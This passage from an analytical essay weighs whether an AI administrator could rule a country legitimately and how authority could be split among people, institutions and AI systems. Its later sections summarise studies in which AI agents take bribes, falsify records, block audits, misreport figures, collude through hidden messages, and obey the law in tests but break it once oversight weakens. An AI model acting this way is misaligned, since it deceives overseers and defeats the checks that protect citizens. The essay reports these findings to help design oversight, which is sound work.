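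Leaders seem to make some difference. Jones and Olken (2004), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied economic growth after leaders died in office, because the timing of such deaths is largely a matter of chance. Growth changed after these deaths, particularly in autocracies, where it tended to improve.

Identifying which leaders were good is much harder. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth since 1950. For about 93 percent of the 650 leaders with enough data, it could not distinguish the contribution from zero. Those leaders may still have affected growth, but luck makes their effects hard to detect. In the paper's simulations, leaders' effects on annual growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5 points for luck in a single year. Over an eight-year term, average luck still has a standard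 deviation of 5/√8, or about 1.8 points. That figure would take about 44 years to fall to half the standard deviation of leaders' effects.

Growth is also a poor guide to benevolence, because an autocrat may want a rich country to tax. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) therefore combines outcomes that a selfish ruler would have less reason to care about, such as health, education and other public goods, into a score for long-term benevolence. It covers more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. Democracies did better in every decade, by more than 0.85 of a standard deviation after adjusting for other factors. For any given score, the share of democracies that reached it was at least as large as the share of autocracies. The researchers could not rule out that some unmeasured difference explains part of the gap. A few countries without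 full democracy, such as Singapore, also score well.

Much of this evidence applies poorly to an AI administrator. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that autocrats who achieved rapid growth probably acted out of self-interest, and a benevolent AI would have different motives. It would not age in office or need to enrich its generals. No country has had a ruler of this kind, so the failures of human autocrats are not proof that it would fail.

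But whatever rulers' motives are, bad rulers last longer when nobody can remove them, and people find it hard to tell good rulers from lucky ones. Telling skill from luck is much easier in individual benefit cases than in national planning. The invented country could assign cases at random to officers or to the AI, have independent reviewers check a sample, and know within weeks which makes fewer mistakes. But the country has only one economy, so if growth rose by a percentage point under the AI's budgets, nobody would know for many years whether the budgets were the reason. The instrumentalist case therefore has the least evidence behind it in national planning, where the AI would have the most power.

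### Mill's passive people and Dahl's guardians

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill rejected the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. He pointed out that the despot would also have to be all-seeing. The despot would need accurate reports from every district and would have only 24 hours a day to attend to them. An AI administrator comes closer to meeting this condition than any king could.

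Mill's main objection to despotism applies even to an all-seeing despot. He argued that people develop judgement and public spirit by taking part in decisions that matter, and that under a despot few have a reason to form opinions because their opinions decide nothing. The result is what he called "a mentally passive people". He also held that governments should be judged partly by how much they improve their citizens, so he concluded that good administration could not make despotism a good form of government.

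An instrumentalist can accept these premises, count passivity as another bad result and ask how bad it is. In a benefits office the loss may be small, because ordinary citizens never decided the 10,000 daily cases. It would be larger if people stopped arguing about the budget because they expected the AI to settle it. Nobody knows how passive people would become, because the studies of people who lost skills after using AI covered particular tasks over minutes or months, not political life over decades.

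Mill considered a despot who allowed free debate. Sooner or later, public opinion would turn against one of his policies. If he always gave way, he would in effect be a constitutional monarch, and if he did not, he would have to suppress the opposition or live with it. An AI administrator that consulted the public would face the same choice. Mill did think that a small expert commission should draft laws, as long as Parliament decided whether to pass them. But he also worked for decades for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and he defended despotism over peoples he considered unready to govern themselves. An AI's supporters could apply this exception to any electorate they thought too ignorant.

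The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), called rule by a specially qualified minority *guardianship*. He agreed that people should often defer to experts. But a patient who follows her doctor's advice still chose the doctor and can refuse the treatment, whereas guardians have the final say. One can put his argument like this:

1. Governing well takes knowledge of what policies will do, and also judgement about which aims matter most and which risks are worth taking.
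2. Expertise provides the knowledge, but nobody has shown that it provides the judgement.
3. Therefore, expertise does not entitle anyone to final control over government.

Suppose one benefit rule would underpay 200 families by 50 each, while another would underpay ten families by 1,000 each. Either way, families lose 10,000 in total. An AI system might predict these figures perfectly, but it could not choose between the rules without deciding how much worse it is to lose 1,000 than 50.

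A supporter of the AI could challenge the second premise by arguing that a model that has learned from much of what people have written about ethics might weigh such losses more thoughtfully than most ministers. This would be hard to establish. Passengers can judge a navigator by whether they reach the port they agreed on beforehand, but citizens often disagree about what their government should aim for. Estlund also argues that even if somebody does know best, this gives them no right to rule, because authority has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

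### Living under a kind master

According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are free only if nobody dominates them. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Power is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces its holder to follow the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A slave is therefore unfree even if his master is kind and never gives an order. A taxpayer may still be free if she and her fellow citizens can effectively contest the tax.

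Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, criticises the argument and restates it in numbered steps, which come down to these:

1. We should want to be free, and so should not want anything to dominate us.
2. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us, even if it never does so.
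3. A friendly superintelligent AI could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. Therefore, we should not want such an AI to exist.

One objection to the third step is that the AI might only carry out what people had decided after discussion. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool for this. But he says that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify themselves and lose power if citizens remain unconvinced. The final check is that citizens can overthrow the government, but a superintelligence could presumably stop them. Designers might try to make the AI incapable of wanting to act against people's interests. Sparrow doubts that they could, and adds that doing so would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of those interests.

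Luck replies that Sparrow's argument would apply equally to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in human choices without human control, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God does not exist. Some people would accept this conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God. Luck's other argument has wider appeal. He imagines that a corrupted humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort, and that a friendly AI stops it. He thinks we should prefer this AI to one that could never act against human interests. He therefore proposes that we want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while leaving room for interference that is right.

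On this reply, the AI does dominate people, but the domination need not be bad. The reply depends on the AI being the right kind of ruler, and Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be. Citizens who cannot remove the AI would have to rely on its own judgement about when interference is right.

Sparrow's second premise may also count too many people as unfree. An army could overthrow most elected governments if enough soldiers agreed to, and the philosopher Thomas Simpson has argued on similar grounds that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Defenders of Pettit can answer that people are free if there are reliable obstacles to such interference, such as the need to persuade thousands of soldiers to join a coup. An AI administrator with a single configuration removes that particular obstacle, since three people might be able to change the configuration.

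The system in the invented country is far from superintelligent, so the argument applies to it only if people have lost control of it in a more ordinary way, for example because the officers who could take over its work have left. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, and here it would increase as the officers left, even if the software never changed. The supplier and the ministry would also share in the domination, because they could alter what the system does.

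### Legitimacy and proper authority

Danaher uses *algocracy* to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in and understand public decisions. An official in an algocracy may have the last word and still be unable to question an algorithm that relies on factors too complex for anyone to follow.

He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures, because mistreating witnesses would not be legitimate just because it made a court's verdicts more accurate, and a respectful process would not be legitimate if it clearly led to terrible decisions. His argument against algocracy starts from the procedural requirement that people be able to understand the decisions that bind them and have some part in making them. Opaque algorithms make both harder, so they threaten legitimacy even if the results improve.

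Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity alone does not make a government illegitimate. It does so when it leads to violations of people's rights or of the government's duties to them, and algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. But the minister and the ministry do have these duties. As long as they remain responsible for the system, a claimant can complain that they let a system they could not explain decide her case.

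The opacity objection also applies less widely now that language models can give claimants a readable explanation. That explanation may not describe how the model reached the decision, but this matters less in a benefit case, because a tribunal can check the stated reasons against the statute and the facts, as it does with a human official. The objection is stronger for a national budget, because there is no comparable statute to check it against.

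In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title phrase for automated systems through which some people exercise power over others by shaping what they know, what they have and what they can choose. Lazar argues that power of some people over others raises objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even when it serves good ends. In his view, these objections are fully answered only if the power is used for the right ends, in the right way and by the right people. Good results meet only the first standard, so they can't fully justify an automatic authority.

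His example of the third standard comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Apple and Google designed the Bluetooth system that contact-tracing apps needed to work well on most phones. They chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not strengthen the manual tracing that health authorities were doing. Lazar argues that the public health authorities of democracies should have made this choice, whether or not the companies struck the right balance.

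The invented country's AI might pass this test at first, because an elected parliament authorised it. That authorisation would carry less weight if later parliaments could not in practice withdraw it, because voters would then be living under an earlier electorate's choice. Even so, Lazar accepts that the good a power does might override the objections to it. Arneson would reject the first premise, because he thinks power over others needs no justification beyond its results.

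### The comparison with central banks

Democracies already give great power to people nobody elected. Central bankers set interest rates, which affect mortgages and jobs. Governments delegate this decision partly because politicians have a reason to cut rates before an election and leave the inflation for later. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, asked in 1997 whether some other decisions, such as the details of tax policy, should go to independent experts. If such delegation is legitimate, it is not obvious why delegating to a more competent AI would be wrong.

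The Bank of England shows what makes such a delegation easier to defend. A nine-member committee has set interest rates there since 1997.

| Feature | Bank of England | AI that decides benefit cases | AI that plans across agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The government sets an inflation target, currently 2 percent | Could come close, because a statute says who qualifies | Could not match it, because "the public good" sets no single target |
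| Reasons given | Publishes minutes and each member's vote, and the governor writes an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than a point | Could do more, with reasons in every case | Could publish reasons, but few outsiders could check them |
| Appointment | Named people, chosen by the government | The ministry could test and approve each version | The same, but no short test shows how a ten-year plan will turn out |
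| Term | Eight years for the governor, without a second term | A contract could expire, if someone else can do the work | The same, but every agency would have to change its plans |
| Legislative override | Parliament can change the law, and ministers can give orders in extreme circumstances | Easy in law, but slow once the officers have gone | Parliament would first need another source of plans |

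An AI that decides benefit cases could match the Bank fairly well on mandate, reasons and appointment, but its match on term and override would depend on the people and records the ministry had kept. A planning AI fails at the first row. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should delegate only when they can state a clear goal and monitor progress, and should keep major choices about values and the distribution of wealth for themselves. A national budget consists largely of such choices.

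The Bank is also judged on inflation figures that a separate body, the Office for National Statistics, calculates, so when inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, everyone could see how far the Bank had missed its target. An AI administrator that supplies the figures on its own performance lacks this check, even if it explains its decisions fully.

The comparison still weakens any claim that power is illegitimate simply because nobody elected its holder. Central banks are not fully accountable either. No member of the committee lost their post over the inflation of 2022. The work is also less purely technical than the mandate suggests, because interest rates move money between savers and borrowers. Someone who thinks an AI planner would lack proper authority may have to accept that central banks lack some too.

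### Risky, or wrong in itself

Some of these arguments support the conclusion that unaccountable rule is dangerous, and others that it is wrong even if the ruler always governs well. The first conclusion depends on the premises that a good ruler may become a bad one, that people without control over the ruler would correct this later than people with control would, or not at all, and that the expected harm outweighs what the ruler does better in the meantime.

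Suppose a well-governing AI has a 2 percent chance each year of starting to govern badly, perhaps because of a faulty update or capture by insiders. If nobody can remove it, the country would have, on average, about 19 bad years in the next 50. If voters always replace a failing system after four years with one as good as the original, the average is fewer than four. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the averages fall to about 1.3 and 0.2. An instrumentalist could then reasonably decide that better government in all the other years was worth the risk. This argument for accountability gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable, provided people can tell that it has.

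The second conclusion depends on the premise that people have a claim to control the power that governs them, or to stand as equals to whoever holds it, and that good results cannot satisfy this claim. Sparrow and Lazar both rely on something like this premise. The conclusion does not require that the system fail, but it does require that people have really lost control. A parliament that could replace the system next month would still have control. To show that the rule is wrong all things considered, and not just in one respect, someone must also argue that the claim outweighs the benefits. Mill's argument does not clearly support one conclusion over the other, because even a despot who never made a mistake could leave people passive, but passivity is itself a bad result.

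Suppose two countries have AI administrators that make identical decisions for 50 years. Citizens of the first country can replace theirs at any election but never want to, while citizens of the second have no way to replace theirs. If Sparrow is right, only the first country's citizens are free. An instrumentalist sees no important difference unless the citizens' lives go differently, and can add that our intuitions about the second country are unreliable, because we know that real rulers go wrong and find it hard to set that knowledge aside in a thought experiment.

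Unaccountable power can seem wrong even when the risk of misuse seems negligible. A woman of 40 whose parents could cancel any decision she made would have a complaint against the arrangement, even if she were certain that they never would. Citizens might have a similar complaint against a faultless AI administrator. People who agree about the complaint could still disagree about whether it would justify using accountable officials instead, if that meant 200,000 more wrong benefit decisions a year.

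## Dividing authority among people, institutions and AI systems

A country may be able to keep its officials accountable while a more accurate AI does most of the work, if it prevents any one system, company or minister from holding all the authority. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French judge and philosopher Montesquieu argued that people lose their liberty when the same person or body makes the laws, carries them out and judges disputes. He thought that people with power tend to extend it until they meet a limit, and that only another power could provide that limit.

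James Madison developed this idea in *The Federalist*, essays from 1787 and 1788 supporting the proposed US Constitution. He thought some overlap between the branches of government, such as a president's veto over legislation, was useful because it let them check one another. The danger arose when whoever held the whole of one power also held the whole of another. Madison also doubted that written boundaries, which he called "parchment barriers", would hold by themselves. He argued that each branch needed the means to resist the others, and that its members needed a personal motive, such as ambition, to do so.

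An AI system doesn't have that motive. A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's work becomes less important, but an AI auditor loses nothing by overlooking a fault. The motive has to come from people, such as the head of an audit office whose reputation depends on finding faults, or a firm that has lost a contract and wants to know why.

### Six powers to divide

The work around the invented country's AI system involves at least six powers that different bodies could hold.

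| Power | Possible holder | What the holder cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The AI system, on behalf of the ministry that needs the work | Approve its own proposals |
| Deciding | Named officials and ministers, or the AI in routine benefit cases | Change the rules for a case it is deciding |
| Paying | The treasury | Choose who receives the money |
| Auditing | An office that reports to parliament and uses an AI from another supplier | Replace a decision with its own |
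| Hearing appeals | A tribunal with its own staff | Take up a case that nobody has brought |
| Changing the system's configuration | The ministry and a board chosen by parliament, acting together | Make a change alone |

The power to change the configuration most resembles the power to make law, because a new instruction affects every later case. If a minister could change the configuration alone, they could alter who receives benefits without asking parliament, and the other five divisions would protect people much less.

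### One tender under divided authority

Suppose the country wants a bridge that will cost about 12 million. The transport agency describes what it needs, and the AI system drafts the criteria for choosing a builder. Before the agency publishes them, the audit office uses its own AI to look for criteria that only one firm could meet. This check is the best chance to catch the kind of manipulation that prosecutors allege in Albania.

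In a tender with nine bidders, the AI system scores the bids and gives its reasons, and three officials choose the winner. The officials can read all nine original bids, and each signs a statement explaining the choice. Neither the ministry nor the board can change how the system scores bids while the tender is open.

The eight losing firms receive their scores and have ten days to appeal to the tribunal, which can suspend the award. The treasury then pays in stages, each time after an engineer confirms that the builder has finished the agreed part of the bridge.

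An official who wanted a particular firm to win would now have to get a biased criterion past the audit office, persuade at least one colleague on the panel, or get the board to agree to a change in the scoring. He would also have to avoid detection by all eight losing firms. They are the closest thing here to Madison's ambitious rivals, because they have engineers and lawyers and stand to gain a 12 million contract.

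The division could still fail if everyone relied on the same source of information. If the system that scored the bids also summarised them for the officials and prepared the tribunal's file, it would influence every stage. The audit office and tribunal therefore need access to the original documents and staff who can read them.

These checks might add a month to a two-year project, but a claimant who needs rent money can't wait that long, and no ministry could convene three officials for each of 10,000 cases a day. For benefits, the country would have to divide power over the rules, the audits and the appeals, and let the AI decide individual cases.

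### Separate regions and suppliers

The country could also run several AI administrators, each with its own configuration. If each of five equal-sized regions had its own system, one that wrongly refused everyone who cared for a sick parent would harm about 20 people a day, compared with 100 if it ran nationally. The fault would also be easier to see than under a single national configuration, because approvals for carers would fall to zero in one region and continue as usual in the other four.

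Regional systems would sometimes treat identical claims differently, and a woman refused a benefit she would have received 20 kilometres away has a reasonable complaint. A national tribunal could settle such differences one by one. Keeping agencies separate can also limit power, since a benefits system without access to tax records can't use them, but their decisions would be less accurate than if they shared data.

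Using two suppliers also helps reviewers find errors, because they can check the cases on which the two systems disagree. Suppose both systems examine every benefit case, each gets 2 percent wrong, and both make the same error in half of those cases. If a case has only two possible outcomes, the systems will disagree in 200 of the 10,000 cases each day, and the first system will be wrong in 100 of those. The country's 50 reviewers can do 800 proper reviews a day, so they can examine every disagreement. If they catch 80 percent of the errors they see, they will find 80 of the first system's 200 errors, and about five more if they spend the rest of their time on random cases. If they reviewed only random cases, they would find about 13.

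The other 100 errors are harder to find because both systems give the same wrong answer. Systems bought from two different companies may still make the same errors, since the companies may have built on the same underlying model or trained on much of the same text. A ministry would have to test how often the systems make the same mistakes before relying on their agreement.

### The limit of adding auditors

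Shared errors limit how much a country can gain by adding AI auditors. Suppose three auditors each miss 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose half of each auditor's misses come from a flaw that all three share. This flaw hides 5 percent of all faults from every auditor. Each auditor also independently misses 5.3 percent of the remaining faults, but all three very rarely miss the same one. In total, all three miss about 5.01 percent of faults, 50 times as many as if their misses were independent.

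| Number of AI auditors | Faults missed if misses are independent | If a tenth of each one's misses are shared | If half of each one's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | Almost none | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Once there are two auditors, adding more with the same flaw would catch almost no additional faults. A less accurate auditor with different weaknesses would help more. For example, if the third auditor were a person who missed 40 percent of faults, independently of which faults the two AI systems missed, the three together would miss 2.1 percent.

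Real models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and co-authors, compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study didn't measure how many faults in a benefits system several AI auditors would all miss, but its results are a reason not to assume that the auditors' errors would be independent.

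Human institutions can share a flaw too. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, parents appealed to the highest administrative court, which was formally independent of the tax authority but repeated the authority's mistake.

#### Auditors that insiders can learn to satisfy

The people an auditor checks can also become too familiar with its standards. An auditor that misses 10 percent of biased criteria will probably stop an official who can submit one only once. If he can submit ten versions, each with an independent 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 65 percent.

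Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, makes a similar argument about governments that inherit an AI system and its checks from their predecessors. Clear and repeatable checks make open violations easier to detect. They also make it easier for people inside the government to find out which actions pass, especially where the law is ambiguous. In Peterson's basic model, the chance that a government with bad intentions finds at least one way through is:

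1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + η × *x* × *s*

Here *x* is how much administration goes through the AI system, and *s* is how standardised the checks are. η measures how much scale and standardisation help insiders, and μ₀ covers opportunities that exist anyway. If μ₀ is zero and *ηxs* is 0.1, the chance is about 10 percent. If the government doubles both scale and standardisation, the chance rises to 33 percent.

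The model isn't fitted to data, so it can't be used to estimate how large the danger is in a real country. It does show that a reform can improve audits and increase the risk of abuse at the same time. Peterson recommends keeping the body that evaluates decisions separate from the one that carries them out, limiting how many versions officials can test, and making abuses quick to reverse. In the invented country, the audit office could allow the transport agency two attempts at a set of criteria and report both to parliament.

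### Where a human veto is useful

A person with a veto can stop an AI system's action without having the power to choose another. This limits what either can do alone, but only if the person can tell when to use the veto. In the benefits office, 50 people had 2.4 minutes for each case. If the system's configuration changed 40 times a year and half of those people reviewed the changes instead, they would have about 156 person-days for each change, assuming 250 working days a year. That is enough to test the change on old cases and telephone some claimants. A human veto is therefore far more practical for changes to rules, budgets and configurations than for individual decisions.

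The person also has to see what she is approving. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studied this with AI agents that managed a simulated fishery. Five agents wrote laws as short programs, tested them and voted on them. Some of the laws removed a member so that the remaining fish would feed the others.

In one experiment, agents from eight models voted on versions of the same law. When the law removed someone immediately and the preview named the victim, 8 percent of votes were in favour. When the law delayed the removal until a future crisis, so that the preview showed no effects, 55 percent of votes were in favour. Giving voters the program's full text did not close the gap, although most of them described the removal in their own words.

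People might vote differently, but ministers and members of parliament also depend on summaries. A change to the invented country's configuration might have no effect on the day of the vote but end support for thousands of people when unemployment next rose. Someone other than the body proposing the change should therefore explain such delayed effects to the board.

### Separation on paper

Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, tested whether a government's structure affects how AI agents behave in it. They built simulated governments in which a language model played each institution, such as the treasury, the parliament or the courts. The institutions exchanged messages and acted within their roles, while a separate program worked out the results.

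Another model then searched the transcripts, divided into 28,112 segments, for abuses such as bribery, false records and blocked audits. A run counted as a governance failure if any segment contained a sufficiently serious abuse. The researchers compared three invented templates, whose names do not refer to real countries.

| Template | Institutions | Structure | Failures with GPT-5 mini | Failures with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
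|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist | 21 | Concentrated executive and central planning | 7 of 8 runs | 4 of 10 runs |
| Socialist | 23 | Elected government and parliament, constitutional court, planning commission, labour and cooperative bodies | 3 of 10 runs | 1 of 10 runs |
| Federal | 28 | Separate executive, legislature and courts, independent agencies and an audit office | 9 of 12 runs | 8 of 10 runs |

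Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that failed almost regardless of structure. Four small Qwen models failed in 70 to 100 percent of runs. They suggest that capable enough models can overwhelm any structure, but their results don't fit this well. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more capable than these Qwen models and failed less often, and the largest Qwen model had fewer severe failures than the next largest.

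Surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 80 percent of runs under the federal template and 10 percent under the socialist one. The paper credits the socialist template with distributed authority and collective oversight, but the federal template has the most explicit checks and balances of the three. Giving institutions separate names and powers was evidently not enough. The same model played every institution in each run, so they lacked separate judgement and the rival ambitions that Madison relied on.

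The experiment can't show which feature of the socialist template helped, because the templates also differ in their economies, roles and number of institutions. Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude's failure rate is 44 to 98 percent under the federal template and below 1 to 45 percent under the socialist one.

The way the study counts failures adds further doubt. If all the segments come from the 180 runs in the main comparison, there are about 156 per run. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 percent of segments would then find a failure in 79 percent of the runs that contained no abuse. People who checked 200 segments mostly agreed with the judge, but a small error rate per segment can become a large one per run. Wrong flags could also make a template look worse if its runs produced more text.

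Despite these problems, the results give a government little reason to assume that agents will check one another just because they are instructed to. Vedanta and Kumaraguru recommend testing a whole arrangement under pressure before giving it real authority. In the invented country, testers could offer the scoring system a bribe or ask the audit system to lose a file, then see whether anyone outside found out.

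#### A powerful agent with and without a limit

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) isolates one feature of a group's structure, the limit on what its most powerful member can take. A community of four AI agents shares a pool worth $120. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to $120, so the agents can take a total of $60 every round without shrinking the pool. The pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The community survives if it lasts 12 rounds.

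In the equal version, all four agents choose at once, and each can take up to $30. Borah compares this with three unequal versions:

- **A boss** sees what the others have taken before choosing, but can still take no more than $30.
- **A king** also chooses last, and can take everything that remains.
- **A king who reports the figures** can also misstate the size of the pool before the others choose.

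For the six models in the paper's main table, the survival rate was on average 53 percent lower with a boss than among equals, 77 percent lower with a king and 87 percent lower with a king who could misreport. Across all eleven models Borah tested, the drops were 35, 73 and 87 percent. The limit's effect is clearest for GPT-5, whose communities survived all five runs with a boss and none with a king.

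An auditor that can detect a fault but can't stop the action provides little protection. In a separate test, the model o4-mini recognised every false announcement about the pool. But when it played all the roles in the game with a lying king, its communities lasted little more than one round on average.

Each condition had only five runs per model, so one run changes a survival rate by 20 percentage points. The agents also pursued their own payoffs. Taking a dollar from the pool earned an agent a third of a dollar and reduced its share of the remainder by a quarter of a dollar, so in any one round the agent gained by taking more, while the group lost. A benevolent king would have left the money in the pool. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a well-meaning administrator would treat the public, and more about what happens if the administrator turns out not to mean well.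 It suggests that in that case a fixed limit, such as a cap on the system's weekly spending, would matter a great deal.

### Rules built into the AI

Institutions can limit an AI system from outside, and its developers can also train it to refuse certain orders. The most detailed proposal, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), argues that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Older proposals would have required programmers to translate each rule into code. Language models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so they could follow a much broader body of law.

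O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their principal into trouble. They give the example of a prison warden who wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner. He forges a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight.

Under US law, the prisoner can sue a human warden, but he could not sue an AI system that ran the prison and did the same, because it is not a legal person. Suing the medical staff or the state might also fail, because the staff would have acted on a note they believed was real and the state might be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that fulfil them. Governments should check that agents will refuse illegal orders before giving them official power, as O'Keefe and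 Ramakrishnan argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025).

Requiring AI systems to follow the law would help most when an order is clearly illegal. Such a system might have refused to run Australia's Robodebt scheme, but it would probably still have demanded the ruinous Dutch childcare benefit repayments, because the highest court had upheld them. It would also follow a bad law that parliament had properly passed.

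The technical side is also uncertain. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) warns of agents that comply during tests and break the law once oversight weakens. Much about law-following AI remains unsettled, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars without trying to present a consensus.

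#### What developers tell their models about power

AI companies already write rules of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, partly because AI could replace the people whose refusal might stop such a seizure.

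For less extreme cases, the document's test is whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether that power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether they are acting openly. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the document's instruction to refuse requests that would "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if they come from Anthropic. The document also calls for extreme caution in giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back, and says Anthropic wants to avoid such decisions for now where possible.

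OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. The late 2025 versions say that people should remain in control of how AI is used, and that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used to erode participation in civic life. They also tell models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources. A model should not even pursue the benefit of humanity as an end in itself. An AI administrator that obeyed this rule would not overrule a minister because it thought the public would be better off.

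Anthropic addresses the conflict between refusal and correction by allowing Claude to decline a task openly, but not to lie, sabotage work or resist shutdown. A minister could then stop a system that refused her order but could not force it to take part in an abuse, though she could still look for another system that would obey.

These rules work better against a coup than against a gradual transfer of power. In the invented country, the system openly requested payroll data and the power to freeze payments, and the ministry considered each request. The requests could therefore pass the tests in Anthropic's document despite their combined effect.

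A refusal built into a model is also a more fragile check than a thousand officers who can each refuse. Copies of one model will mostly object or comply together, so a single flaw in training, or one wording of an order that gets past the rule, can remove the whole check.

The company that wrote the rule can also change it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published an essay objecting to the name "constitution" on the grounds that a constitution allocates power and protects people by limiting their rulers, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, replies in effect that the document should remain easy to amend, because it is an early attempt at very hard questions. This is sensible for a developer that is still learning, but a government should not count a document that the developer can easily change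 as one of its own checks. The invented country could require its board to approve any new version of the model, including any change to these rules, before the ministry uses it.

### Courts and parliaments with AI of their own

Courts and legislatures will struggle to check an AI administrator if only the ministry has AI. If they had AI too, as Caputo proposes, a parliamentary committee could ask its own system which assumptions a budget depends on, what would happen if those assumptions were wrong, and what the alternatives would cost.

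Caputo would require agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, how they tested and monitor it, and which version made each decision. Courts would then defer to an agency if it had audited its AI against set standards of accuracy and fairness, and would no longer defer simply because of the agency's expertise. Audits of a benefits service could estimate its overall error rate, which individual appeals cannot do.

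Caputo gives AI a much smaller role in decisions that depend on contested values, such as how to weigh a drug's safety against patients' access to it. In these cases, AI should set out the options and who would gain or lose from each, and leave the choice to democratic institutions. Otherwise it might make a political choice look neutral.

If the ministry, the auditor and the court all use closely related AI models, the auditor could miss a fault for the same reason the ministry did, and the court could then defer to the audit. Parliament and the courts therefore need a different AI supplier where possible, and some staff who can test an answer without AI. They also need the ministry's original data, not just its summaries.

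### Cost, delay and collusion

Dividing authority costs money, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose an AI decision in the benefits office costs 0.50 and an employee costs 60,000 a year. A second supplier's system that examined every case would cost 1.25 million a year, the 50 reviewers 3 million and an audit team of 40 another 2.4 million. The total is about 6.7 million, compared with 60 million for the 1,000 officers, so the ministry would still keep most of its savings. The second AI system is the cheapest of these checks, so a ministry under pressure is more likely to keep it and dismiss the people, who are less likely to share the first system's flaws.

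Delay may be the greater problem. Caputo describes how the United States took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule. Such procedures began as ways to hold agencies to account, but so many have accumulated that ordinary people can hardly follow them, and companies with good lawyers use them best. If the invented country added a new check after every scandal, the checks could become as hard to understand as the AI.

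Every veto also protects existing rules, including mistaken ones. In Rehm's fishery, communities facing severe scarcity often voted down laws that would have reduced the number of mouths to feed, and then collapsed. When one agent could pass laws alone, the share of communities that survived without starvation rose from 2.5 to 15 percent, but that difference could be due to chance. A country can reduce this problem by making it easier to suspend a harmful rule than to introduce a new one. For example, one tribunal might be able to stop income averaging on its own, while starting it would need the consent of both the ministry and the board.

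Finally, the separate bodies might work together against the public. Vedanta and Kumaraguru point out that AI agents with different roles can collude, shift blame and split up records so that no single action looks wrong. Borah cites research in which language models coordinated through hidden messages. The country could forbid private communication between the scoring system and the audit system, and keep the logs with a body that runs neither. These measures would not stop two systems with the same training from making compatible choices without communicating, which is another reason to use different models and include some people.

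### A state too weak to use AI

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier warn that a government could make its AI too slow and restricted to do its job. They build on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Very capable AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. It could give the state overwhelming powers of surveillance and control, producing a "despotic Leviathan". Or it could strengthen companies and other private groups so much that the state can no longer govern them, leaving an "absent Leviathan".

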